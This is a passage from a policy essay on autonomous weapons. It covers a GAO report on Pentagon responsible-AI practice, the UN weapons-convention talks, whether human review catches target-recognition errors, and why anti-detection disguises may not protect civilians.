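In a report published in October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to Eisner's article for KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of them said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment. The ten included projects for target recognition and for seeing through camouflage, according to a picture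 caption in the same article.

Ten projects can't represent 300, some were at an early stage, and the guidelines are a non-binding memo. But the engineering answer relies most on monitoring after deployment, since developers can't retrain a detector against a disguise they haven't noticed. The office that promotes the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

### The case for prohibition and the UN talks

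The ICRC, by contrast, wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots make a similar case in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), citing the risks of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and a loss of accountability.

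The argument from unpredictability depends on three of the premises: detectors fail on some inputs, defences and testing don't remove the failures, and the consequences are grave. It applies even without an adversary, because snow or an unfamiliar posture can also make a weapon unpredictable. The separate call to ban weapons that target people depends even less on these failures, because correctly detecting a person doesn't settle whether attacking them would be lawful.

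A supporter of such weapons could argue that a known error rate is a form of predictability. If tests show that a weapon misidentifies 2 per cent of its targets, a commander can weigh that figure as they would the spread of artillery shells. This is reasonable when the test conditions match those of the battle. Disguises weaken the argument because they let an opponent create the conditions in which the error rate is highest, but they don't affect how widely shells scatter.

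Diplomacy has moved slowly. On 4 September, a group of government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons finished a draft of possible rules for AI weapons. In the final stage, the United States and Russia secured the removal of requirements that the weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably" and that a human verify AI-selected targets before a strike, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays the Washington Post. Those requirements would have been the most relevant to target recognition, because a state would have had to show how its detector behaves outside the test range.

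The convention's review conference then met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but major arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026). Decisions need the consent of all 128 parties. The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

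Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Some observers and former officers think states should be ready to consider a process outside the existing UN framework, so that no single country could block an agreement. But a treaty made that way might not bind the countries that make most of the weapons.

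### The case that human review is enough

Officials often answer concerns about AI errors by saying that a person makes the decision. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been "in the loop", and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 update, disputes this reading, pointing out that the phrase never appeared in department policy. The 2023 text still calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not rule out a weapon that selects its own targets after launch.

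Practice may also change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

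Other governments use different terms for the human's role. The Cove, an Australian Army site, lists "appropriate human oversight" for the United Kingdom, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO and "meaningful human control" for a group of 42 states. None of these phrases specifies whether the human must look at anything the detector didn't report.

Human review is enough only if people catch the software's mistakes. Reviewers can reasonably be expected to catch false alarms if they have time and a clear picture. To catch what the software misses, someone has to watch the original video or an independent sensor, which loses much of the labour saving that led armies to buy the software.

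### The idea that people could protect themselves

Some people draw a more hopeful lesson, that anyone who fears a machine that hunts people could wear a disguise that stops it from recognising them as human. This assumes that evasion is easy for civilians as well as armies, and that the machine looks for people in order to attack them. If a sentry gun treated every human in its area as an enemy, a working disguise would protect the wearer and have no downside.

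Elsewhere, it is doubtful that civilians would gain from wearing a pattern designed to defeat detection software. They can't test whether it works, and at the published success rates a detector would still find them in many video frames. The pattern doesn't protect them from a shell, or from a drone whose pilot is watching the video. If soldiers wear the same design, the pilot may mistake a civilian for a soldier. Software that misses a civilian may also leave that person out of a civilian count that would otherwise have stopped a strike.

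Much of the protection that the law of war gives people depends on recognition. Medics wear a red cross so that the enemy can identify them, and surrendering soldiers raise their hands. A disguise that hides someone from a weapon's software can also hide the sign that should protect them.
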